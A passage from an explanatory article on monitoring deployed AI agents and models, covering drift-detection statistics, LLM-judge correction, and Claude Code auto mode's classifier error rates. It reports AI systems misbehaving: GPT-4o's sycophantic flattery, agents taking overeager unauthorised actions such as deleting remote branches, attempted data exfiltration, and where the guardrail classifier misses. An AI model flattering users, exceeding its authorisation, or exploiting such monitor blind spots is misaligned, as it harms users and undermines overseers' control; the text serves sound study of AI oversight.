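The rule for combining the columns' results matters as much as the test. By default, Evidently AI, which Singh lists among the tools used, reports drift in a dataset only when at least half of the columns have drifted. With a 35% false-alarm rate per column, that rule would raise an alarm on about 18% of days instead of nearly all of them. But it would usually miss a change in a single column, such as the shift in age that Singh describes.

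The Bonferroni correction is a standard way to limit false alarms across many checks. It divides the acceptable overall false alarm rate by the number of checks. To keep the overall rate for 14 columns at or below 5%, a team tests each column at 0.05/14, or about 0.36%. The guarantee holds even when columns are related, as run length and token count are.

The correction also increases misses. If an ordinary 5% test would catch a certain change half the time, the corrected test would catch it only about 17% of the time. A 5% daily false-alarm rate still means one or two days with false alarms each month. Checking the same metric continuously needs its own correction. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that an uncorrected test of a language-model judge's scores raised alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

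### Which of Singh's results hold up

The published figures do not support Singh's claim that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for KS, MMD and LSDD but also reduced detection. Each detector's false-alarm average is the same with and without the correction at all ten batch sizes. At 200 records, where Singh illustrates the reduction, MMD has no false alarms in either version. The detection results include only the uncorrected version, so they cannot show whether the correction reduced detection. Singh also gives the corrected significance level as about 0.007, which is 0.05/7, not 0.05/14.

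The uncorrected detectors also raised suspiciously few alarms. Across all batch sizes and repeats, Singh simulated 1,500 days. MMD makes one comparison a day, so a 5% test should have raised about 75 false alarms, but the averages add up to only nine. That is 0.6% of days, close to the 0.7% expected at Singh's stricter level, so Singh may have used that level for both versions. For KS, the "standard" version may also have already included a correction. Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, the documentation for a library that Singh lists, describes a built-in correction across columns, and Seldon's code applies Bonferroni by default.

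The PSI results also differ from the theory. Potgieter and colleagues explain that, in large samples without drift, n × PSI follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. This makes it possible to predict how many alarm days 14 independent columns should produce:

| Records per batch | Average PSI by chance | Predicted alarm days out of 30 | Days Singh found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 29.9 | 30 |
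| 100 | 0.09 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | Almost 0 | 1.6 |

The theory fits at 50 records but predicts far too few alarms at 100 and 150. Part of the gap arises because the approximation gives rates that are too low for small samples. At 100 records and a threshold of 0.25, Potgieter and colleagues' simulated rate was about three times the theoretical one. But tripling the rate per column would still give only about 16 alarm days at 100 records.

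Rare values could explain more of it. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out that PSI becomes infinite when a category appears in one set of data but not the other. Software that replaces the zero with a tiny number can still return a large PSI. Census records contain uncommon values, such as rare countries of birth, that a batch of 100 will often miss. Singh does not describe how the code treated empty bins, so this explanation is a guess.

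The result at 50 records still holds despite these problems, because both the theory and a separate simulation by Potgieter and colleagues support it. The drop near 200 records depends on the number of bins, the number of columns and how common each value is, so it is not a general rule. The ranking of the detectors is based on only one dataset and one type of drift.

Singh also tested census records, not agent traces. PSI uses only the number of records in each bin, so the same arithmetic applies to the tools an agent calls or the length of its runs. But Singh drew the records independently. Live runs are often related, which would probably cause more alarms.

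### Matching the threshold to the sample size

du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to set a threshold for a particular sample size. A team takes the shares recorded in its baseline, draws a random batch as large as a live one and calculates PSI. It repeats this many times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the simulated batches exceed. With ten bins, the chi-square approximation puts this threshold at about 0.34 for 50 records and 0.034 for 500. If a workflow grows, the team has to calculate the threshold again.

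In very large samples, a matched threshold can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the change is highly significant on a standard test. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose testing whether a change exceeds an amount the team has decided to tolerate, such as five percentage points in any category.

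In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) ran into the sample-size problem with a monitor designed for agents. They simulated 17 agents at a financial institution. The monitor converts an agent's written reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. For agents in the highest risk tier, it measures the distance between the average embedding of 500 baseline runs and that of the latest 100 live runs.

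A common shortcut for finding the normal distance is to split the 500 baseline runs in half and compare the halves. But an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250, so the shortcut sets the threshold too low for 100-run averages. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, healthy agents in the highest tier exceeded that threshold about 90% of the time.

The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. That sum is 0.008 for the two halves and 0.012 for the live comparison, so the typical live distance is 50% larger. The simulated embeddings contain 128 numbers, and the distance combines chance differences across all of them, so it varies little from one comparison to the next. By a rough calculation, the 5% threshold is only about 20% above the typical distance between halves, so most healthy agents would exceed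 it.

Narayanan and Nagaraj then set the threshold by drawing 1,000 pairs of samples from the baseline runs, with 500 runs in one sample and 100 in the other. They did the same for the lower tiers, using sample sizes that matched each tier. All ten healthy agents stayed within their limits, and the monitor flagged all seven agents whose reasoning they had altered. In the lowest tier, where the baseline had only 50 runs, the earlier shortcut had set the threshold too high, and one altered agent had received only a mild warning.

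The simulation used a single random seed, a large artificial change, and random numbers in place of real reasoning. It therefore cannot show how well the monitor would detect drift in a real agent, but the false alarms follow from the sample sizes.

### Why monitors on unrecorded signals become noise

Suppose the invented shop adds a monitor that flags any refund run with more than 12 tool calls, because 12 seems like a lot. Nobody has recorded how many calls a normal run makes. Assume that 1% of runs are bad and that 80% of the bad runs exceed 12 calls. The monitor's precision still depends on how many good runs do the same:

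| Good runs with more than 12 calls | Alarms per 10,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 89% |
| 2% | 278 | 29% |
| 20% | 2,060 | 4% |

Without a baseline, the team does not know which row describes its workflow. It does not know the false-alarm rate, so it cannot calculate the precision. It also cannot tune the threshold sensibly. Raising the threshold from 12 to 15 calls would remove some false alarms and some correct alarms, but the team could not predict how many of each.

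In the bottom row, staff would open about 25 alarms for each bad run they found. They would soon learn that an alarm usually means nothing, and would give correct alarms no more attention than false ones. A week without alarms would not be reassuring either, because the threshold might be too high.

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a research group that monitors disease data. Its reviewers faced thousands of alerts a day, so they abandoned them and looked at whatever data they thought might matter, for example because of something in the news. When the alerts were uninteresting, the reviewers could not tell whether nothing unusual had happened that day or the thresholds were wrong.

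The group replaced the alerts with a ranking of the most unusual data points and reported a 54-fold increase in reviewers' efficiency. Reviewers can start at the top of the ranking and stop when they run out of time. Ranking the data points still requires a record of expected values to compare them against.

Hospitals and security teams have similar problems. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and other studies that found slower responses to real events as a result. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. It attributes such figures partly to the rarity of attacks, so missing baselines are not the only cause.

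A team can learn a monitor's normal alarm rate after switching it on, as long as someone counts the alarms. Because almost all runs are good, the share of runs that trigger the monitor is close to its false-alarm rate. If reviewers also record whether each alarm was correct, they can estimate precision directly. The team can collect both figures while the monitor runs silently, before it interrupts anyone.

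A short trial gives only a rough estimate, however. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gives an upper limit for a monitor that raises no alarm in n independent trials without a change. With 95% confidence, its false-alarm rate is at most:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 trials without a false alarm, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. If each day counts as one trial, the rate could still be almost 10% a day after a month without a false alarm.

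Some rules do not need a baseline. If an agent tries to delete the shop's payment database, one attempt is reason enough to stop the run.

### Signals recorded but never checked against outcomes

A team can estimate a signal's false-alarm rate by recording the signal, but to measure its recall, the team also needs to know which runs were bad. Suppose the shop records its tool calls and finds that 2% of runs exceed 12. It can now predict how many alarms staff will receive and adjust the threshold if that is too many or too few. But if good and bad runs are equally likely to exceed 12 calls, staff would find as many bad runs by opening the same number at random.

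A detector can also correctly report a change that does no harm. After Christmas, the shop might receive more requests about unwanted gifts, which the agent handles as well as before. *When to Trust a PFN*, a 2026 study of drift detection for models that make predictions from tables, treats an alarm as false unless accuracy has fallen by more than chance would explain, a limit it sets at 4.8 percentage points for 1,280 test cases. A drift detector that monitors only incoming requests cannot distinguish changes that reduce accuracy from those that don't.

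A recorded signal can even improve while the work gets worse. Şenol tested language models in 100-turn conversations that required them to track changing quantities, such as stock in several warehouses. Şenol also measured stability, which is how similar a model's answers are when it is asked the same question several times. For GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20, while stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

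A monitor set to raise an alarm when stability fell would not have raised one at any point during the decline. Şenol had complete stability measurements for only this one model, and the tasks were narrower than most agent work. But the tasks had an exact answer at every turn, so Şenol could compare stability with accuracy.

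## Measuring answer quality with an automated judge and a few human labels

Unlike Şenol's test tasks, most agent work has no exact answer. When a customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle, someone has to read the trace and decide whether the agent followed the returns policy. People do this fairly accurately, but a team can collect only a few human labels. An automated judge can score every run, but it makes systematic errors, so a quality monitor that relies on it can raise an alarm because of the judge's errors rather than the agent's.

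### How a judge's errors distort the pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the judge's two kinds of error affect the pass rate that a team sees:

measured pass rate = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

Here g is the share of answers that are actually good, a is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and c is the share of bad answers that it rejects. In one of their examples, a is 90% and c is 70%. This judge passes 84% of all answers when 90% are good, and 60% when only half are good.

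The judge also makes changes look smaller, because it multiplies them by a + c − 1, which is 0.6 here. A fall in real quality from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 84% to 78%. To detect it, a team needs about four times as many scores as it would with perfect labels.

Many teams check a judge by counting how often it agrees with people, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, the best judge agreed with people 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance probably explains only part of that gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The raw figure also leaves out cases that people called a tie.

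Two of the judges each gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs but strongly favoured answers in one position. Rerunning such a judge would not reveal the error.

### When the judge changes and the agent does not

A constant bias does less harm to a monitor that looks for changes, because the baseline contains the same bias. But a new judge model can have a different bias. The table shows three invented situations in the refund workflow:

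| Situation | Runs that are good | Good runs the judge passes | Bad runs the judge passes | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 90% | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Stricter judge, same agent | 90% | 88% | 10% | 80.2% |
| More lenient judge, worse agent | 80% | 98% | 40% | 86.4% |

With the stricter judge, the pass rate falls by 7.3 points although the agent works as well as before. If the judge scores 400 runs a day, the standard error of the daily pass rate is about 1.7 points, so a monitor would almost certainly report quality drift. With the more lenient judge, the pass rate falls by only about one point when real quality falls by ten.

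An automated judge's scores can shift when its model version changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33.

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written reasons fitted each proposal, so a person who read only the reasons would not have noticed the problem. On code reviews, however, its scores separated good work from bad. A team should therefore test a new judge on the kind of work it will score.

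Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of cases before a team switches judges. If the new judge gives most cases the same score, the team should not use it. If it ranks the cases differently, the team should rescore its earlier work or keep the old judge. If the scores have only shifted up or down, the team can adjust the scale. The exact limits are provisional, because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing much of their data.

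A provider can also change a judge without telling its customers. Li detects this with 200 cases that people labelled once. After every fifth live item, the current judge rescores one of these cases. The agent's work cannot affect these cases, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge has changed.

Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method detected the change in all 60 simulated streams on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 live items. With 50 labelled cases and one check every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. When Li simulated a much stricter judge, these infrequent checks came too late, and the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in at least 48 of 60 streams.

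### Correcting the judge with human labels

Fixed cases can show that the judge has changed, but they do not measure the agent's current quality. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many automated scores with a few fresh human labels. Their method tracks the error rate, but the same calculation works for quality:

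estimated quality = average judge score on unlabelled runs + average of (human label − judge score) on labelled runs

In an invented example, the shop's stricter judge passes 80.2% of 400 unlabelled runs. Staff label another 50 runs and pass 45 of them, while the judge passes 40. Adding this 10-point gap to 80.2% gives an estimate of 90.2%, close to the true 90%. The judge's strictness lowers its pass rate on the unlabelled runs and widens the gap by the same amount, so on average it cancels out.

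The estimate still varies by chance, mainly because the labelled sample is small. For the same invented workflow, with 50 labelled and 400 unlabelled runs, the standard errors are:

| Method | Original judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Judge average plus the gap | 4.0 points | 5.1 points |
| The same, with the best weight on judge scores | 3.3 points | 3.5 points |

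Each disagreement between the judge and a person adds noise to the gap, so without a weight the original judge barely helps and the stricter one makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone. Zhang and colleagues multiply every judge score by a weight that the method recalculates from recent data. A weight of zero would leave only the human labels. In this example the best weights are 0.55 for the original judge and 0.39 for the stricter one.

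The labelled runs must be a random sample of current traffic. If staff instead chose a sample in which half the runs were bad, to learn more about the original judge's mistakes, the average gap would be −7.5 points instead of +2.5, and the estimate would be 80% instead of 90%.

Lee and colleagues use a different correction that avoids this problem:

estimated quality = (measured pass rate + c − 1) / (a + c − 1)

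For the original judge, this gives (0.875 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.8 − 1), or 90%, whatever the mix of good and bad runs in the labelled sample. But the calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on labelled and live runs. If the team changes the judge, it has to measure those rates again.

A correction also cannot make a weak judge informative. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers. With every judge, the corrected estimate varied more than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

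### How a team can check at every step

Repeating an ordinary test whenever new data arrive adds false alarms, just as checking many columns does. If the team keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

A bound that holds at every step avoids this. The idea comes from betting. If a gambler starts with €1, plays only fair games and can never go into debt, the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long they play.

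A monitor can keep an imaginary stake in the same way and bet that the error rate has passed a limit. The bets are fair or unfavourable while the error rate stays within the limit, so the stake rarely grows much, but it tends to grow if the error rate rises well above the limit. A monitor that raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Li's monitor for judge changes works this way, and it raised false alarms on about 3% of unchanged streams, far fewer than the uncorrected test.

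Zhang and colleagues use related mathematics to calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. They also calculate an upper bound on the normal error rate from data collected before release. The monitor raises an alarm when:

lower bound on average error > upper bound on normal error + tolerated increase

The lower bound remains valid no matter how often a team checks it, but it has to be more conservative than a bound for a single check, which delays alarms.

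The guarantee assumes that cases are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that live interactions often are not independent, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back to the model.

### How much sooner the alarm comes

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from several benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with a known correct answer, which stood in for a human label, and 15 without. A second model answered all the questions, and when the two models disagreed, the monitor treated Qwen2-VL-2B's answer as a probable error.

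From step 200, the researchers added harder questions that Qwen2-VL-2B could not answer correctly. Its average error rate passed the limit at about step 280. The combined method raised an alarm near step 500, and the method that used only human labels raised one at about step 530.

The gain was therefore small. The delay after the error rate passed the limit fell by 12%, from about 250 steps to 220. The team would have saved about 30 human labels, but by then the second model would have answered 7,500 unlabelled questions. The gain may still be worthwhile for a team that already runs a judge on its traffic.

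A more accurate second model helped more. With GPT-4.1, the alarm came at step 450 on average, compared with step 509 for the weakest model tested, but GPT-4.1's delay was still about 170 steps.

The delay in days depends on how many runs people label each day. If the invented shop labelled 20 runs a day and its judge scored another 300, a delay of 220 steps would last 11 days. With one labelled run and 15 judged runs a day, it would last more than seven months. A team could not rely on this monitor to stop a sudden failure.

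The delay occurs partly because the method averages all errors since monitoring began. Suppose the error rate jumped once at step 200 and then stayed level. For the average to pass the limit at step 280, the jump must have been 3.5 times the tolerated increase. If the same jump came after 2,000 good steps, the average would not pass the limit until step 2,800.

A team can avoid this by restarting the average after each release. But each restart creates another chance of a false alarm, so the team has to divide its total false-alarm allowance among the restarts.

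In a separate test without a harmful change, Zhang and colleagues set a false-alarm target of 15%, and the measured rate stayed below it throughout. Their other experiments used a default total false-alarm target of 25%. A team that wanted a 5% limit would have to wait longer for an alarm.

The combined method can even raise an alarm later than human labels alone would. Adding and subtracting judge scores widens the range of possible estimates, and the bound has to allow for that. This delays the alarm unless the judge reduces the variation enough to compensate.

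Monitoring without human labels can miss a rise in errors. In an image classification test, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only human labels raised one at about step 800. A method without labels from live data raised no alarm during the test.

### How Sierra and Netflix check their judges

Sierra, a company that provides customer service agents, uses automated judges to review every conversation. Its *Who monitors the monitors?* describes how the company builds each monitor. Staff first write a precise definition of the behaviour they want to detect and choose examples from real conversations. Several models then evaluate these conversations, and staff compare the results with their own labels.

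When the results differ, the definition may be too broad, too narrow or missing context. Staff revise it, add the difficult cases to the training and evaluation sets, and repeat the process until the models' results match consistently. Customers can also define their own monitors, which go through the same process.

In one of Sierra's examples, a customer asks about a late order, and the agent twice asks for an order number that the customer says they have already given. The customer then writes "omg can you please just return my item". The message contains no swearing or direct complaint, so a monitor that looked only for angry words would miss the frustration. With a precise definition and examples, the judge can consider the repeated question and the sudden change of request.

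Sierra does not report how many conversations its staff label, how often the models agree with those labels, or how many false alarms and misses the finished monitors produce. It also does not say whether staff retest a monitor when the judge model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing a judge's error rates and the number of labelled cases behind them. Without these figures, outsiders cannot estimate the precision of Sierra's alarms. Testing the monitors on hand-picked conversations would not give that precision either, because those conversations probably contain far more problems than ordinary traffic.

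Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), taking the majority of five verdicts on each case from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining different model families also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Sierra's comparison with staff labels is therefore the more important check.

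Netflix has published more about how it checks a judge after deployment. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that reviews short messages about why a film or series might suit a viewer. During a five-week test, the system produced hundreds of thousands of messages a week. At least three people labelled each message in a weekly sample of about 300, and the majority verdict counted as the correct label.

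Netflix then measured how well the judge and each person matched the majority. An alert would go off if the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the people's average, so the limit was less strict in weeks when people also found the messages hard. No alert went off during the test.

That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because three people are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. Suppose three raters matched the majority on 98%, 94% and 84% of messages. The limit would be about 78%, so the judge could perform much worse than any of the raters without triggering an alert.

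The weekly reviews found problems that the agreement scores did not show. Some messages met every required criterion but were confusing or oddly worded. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. A judge can match its human labels closely and still miss a fault that the guidelines do not mention.

### When good ratings hid a worse model

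OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. The model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

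The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results from users.

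The A/B test was not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI says such tests include thumbs ratings among their measures, and it had also trained the model on thumbs ratings. If training taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, the same behaviour could improve its test results.

A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but approval was the wrong measure of this fault. The correction that Zhang and colleagues use has the same limit, because it moves the judge's average towards whatever the human labels measure. If the invented shop used customers' ratings as its labels, a polite but false refund message could count as a success.

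After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say which signals revealed the problem, so we cannot tell from its account whether an automatic monitor would have detected it sooner. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

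OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. A sycophancy evaluation can catch that fault if it returns but may miss a different one. The expert testers had noticed that something was wrong, though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

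## Guardrail trigger rates: Claude Code's auto mode

A guardrail checks an agent's action before it happens, whereas quality scores usually arrive afterward. Teams can also monitor how often a guardrail fires. Anthropic has published error rates for one guardrail, the auto mode of its coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands or changing files. In auto mode, a classifier (here a second language model) approves or blocks actions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

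### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, describes a classifier that checks riskier tool calls, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. Routine actions, such as reading files, skip the check. In stage one, the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a call, it examines the call again in stage two and reasons in writing before it answers. Stage two costs more but runs only on flagged calls.

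The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks context. For example, if the agent looks up the name of a user's job on a shared computer and then cancels that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name or made it up.

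When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry rather than ending the session. OpenAI uses a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, and reports that in internal use Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the reviewer's refusals.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This rule monitors the guardrail's trigger rate, since three blocks in a row amount to a 100% rate over the last three actions checked. OpenAI's system similarly stops a run after repeated refusals.

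The rule works only if someone is there to answer. Claude Code originally ended an unattended session that reached either limit, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. So a team that runs agents overnight has to count the refusals itself and set its own alert.

### Error rates after each stage

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

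| Actions | Error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a codebase) from a remote server.

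Stage two cut the false alarms in 10,000 calls from about 850 to 40, but it also let through about one in nine of the overeager actions that stage one had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. Seventeen percent of 52 actions is nine, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the false-alarm rate, based on 10,000 calls, runs from about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 6.6% after stage one does not match any whole number of actions, since three of 52 is 5.8% and four is 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it does not explain the figure.

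These intervals account only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the real miss rate is higher. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune stage one, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new cases.

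### How many blocks are correct

The precision of the blocks depends on how often the agent attempts something overeager, and Anthropic has not published that rate. The table applies the formula for precision to three assumed rates, with 17% misses and 0.4% false alarms:

| Overeager calls | Blocks per 10,000 checked calls | Correct blocks | Overeager calls let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 123 | 68% | 17 |
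| 1 in 1,000 | 48 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41 | 2% | 0.2 |

If one call in 1,000 is overeager, about 17% of blocks are correct. (The miss rate is also about 17%, by coincidence.) Stage one alone would have a precision of about 1%, because it would raise about 850 false alarms for every nine correct ones.

The uncertainty about misses hardly matters here. If the classifier missed 30% of overeager actions instead of 17%, precision would fall only to 15%.

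The number of blocks, however, is a poor measure of the danger. Between the last two rows, overeager calls become ten times rarer, but blocks fall only from 48 to 41, which is within ordinary variation.

### Three blocks in a row

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 checked calls contains about two false blocks on average. If errors are independent, the chance of false alarms on three particular calls in a row is 0.004³. A run of three can start at any of 498 calls, so the chance per session is:

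498 × 0.004³ ≈ 0.00003

That is about 3 in 100,000. If errors were independent, three blocks in a row would almost always mean that the agent was trying to do something it should not.

One false block makes another more likely, because the agent often tries something similar after a refusal and the classifier still lacks the same information. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing context about the user's infrastructure, such as which storage belongs to the user's company. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, reports that when the classifier blocked legitimate commands to restart services, Claude retried them one by one, which added more false alarms.

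Even a small dependence between false blocks makes three in a row much more likely. Suppose the overall false-alarm rate stays at 0.4%, but a call that follows a false block has a 10% chance of being falsely blocked too. Three in a row would then occur in about 2% of 500-call sessions. With a 50% chance, they would occur in about 22%.

Three blocks in a row are therefore weak evidence of danger, but still a sensible reason to call in a person. That person can stop an agent that keeps trying to reach a harmful result, or approve an action that the classifier blocked because it lacked context. A team should not report each handover as a prevented accident.

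The limit of 20 has a different weakness, because it stays the same however long the session is. Independent false alarms would almost never reach it in a session of 500 checked calls, but in a session of 5,000 they would average 20, so about half of such sessions would reach the limit without any overeager action. Users cannot change either limit, but a team that builds its own monitor could avoid this problem by counting only the blocks among the last 500 calls.

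### What a 10% denial rate means

Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, describes how three companies use auto mode. One of them, Gusto, found in its own analysis that roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained at least one denial. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the classifier has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks. Anthropic's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), makes the same claim.

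False alarms alone could produce that figure if Gusto's sessions were long enough. The formula for a drift detector that checks many columns applies here too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls would contain at least one false block.

For sessions of 10 checked calls, the formula gives 4%, so the other 6 points would have to come from something else, such as real problems or a higher false-alarm rate at Gusto than at Anthropic. For sessions of 100 checked calls, it gives 33%, so Gusto's false-alarm rate would have to be lower than Anthropic's. Gusto has not published the length of its sessions.

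Claude Code also refuses an action when the classifier fails to return a verdict, for example because a server takes too long to respond. A count of refusals in transcripts can include these failures, so a slow server could look like a rise in risky behaviour.

Vorwerck also quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, who said the few blocks he encountered made sense. This suggests that some blocks were correct, but one person's recollection is not enough to estimate what share were.

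To find out, Gusto could take a random sample of denials and have someone who knows each task read the trace and mark whether each block was right. If 17 of 100 were right, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from about 11% to 26%, narrow enough to rule out most blocks being correct.

Claude Code already keeps most of the necessary records. It lists recent denials, and Anthropic's configuration guide describes a hook, a small program that runs after each denial and can save the exact action. The refusal usually names the rule that the action matched, so a team can calculate precision for each rule. How often users retry a blocked action is a poor substitute for labels, because users may approve the retry out of habit.

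A team cannot find misses by labelling blocked calls, because misses are overeager calls that the guardrail allowed. If one call in 1,000 were overeager and the guardrail missed 17% of those, only about one allowed call in 5,900 would be overeager. The team would have to read thousands of harmless calls to find one miss, so it has to rely on incidents noticed later or on test cases it plants.

A change in the trigger rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what else changed. Anthropic has added blocking rules in several versions of Claude Code and replaced the default classifier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Sonnet 5. Either change could move the rate even if the agent's behavior stays the same. A team that starts using a new cloud service may also see more blocks until it configures the classifier to trust that service. Saving the software version and the matched rule with every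 denial makes these causes easier to tell apart.

### How carefully people approve actions

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what people would have caught. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone cannot show this, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still accept 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This is consistent with people reading plans more carefully, but they can also reject a plan because they prefer another design.

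An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing harmful. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the published counts, it is possible to work out how the two overlapped:

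| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that were hard for the classifier to judge were apparently hard for people too, so adding a tired reviewer behind it would have helped little.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. Some of the testers' decline might reflect a difference in who reached 50 prompts, since those who clicked quickly would have got there sooner. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

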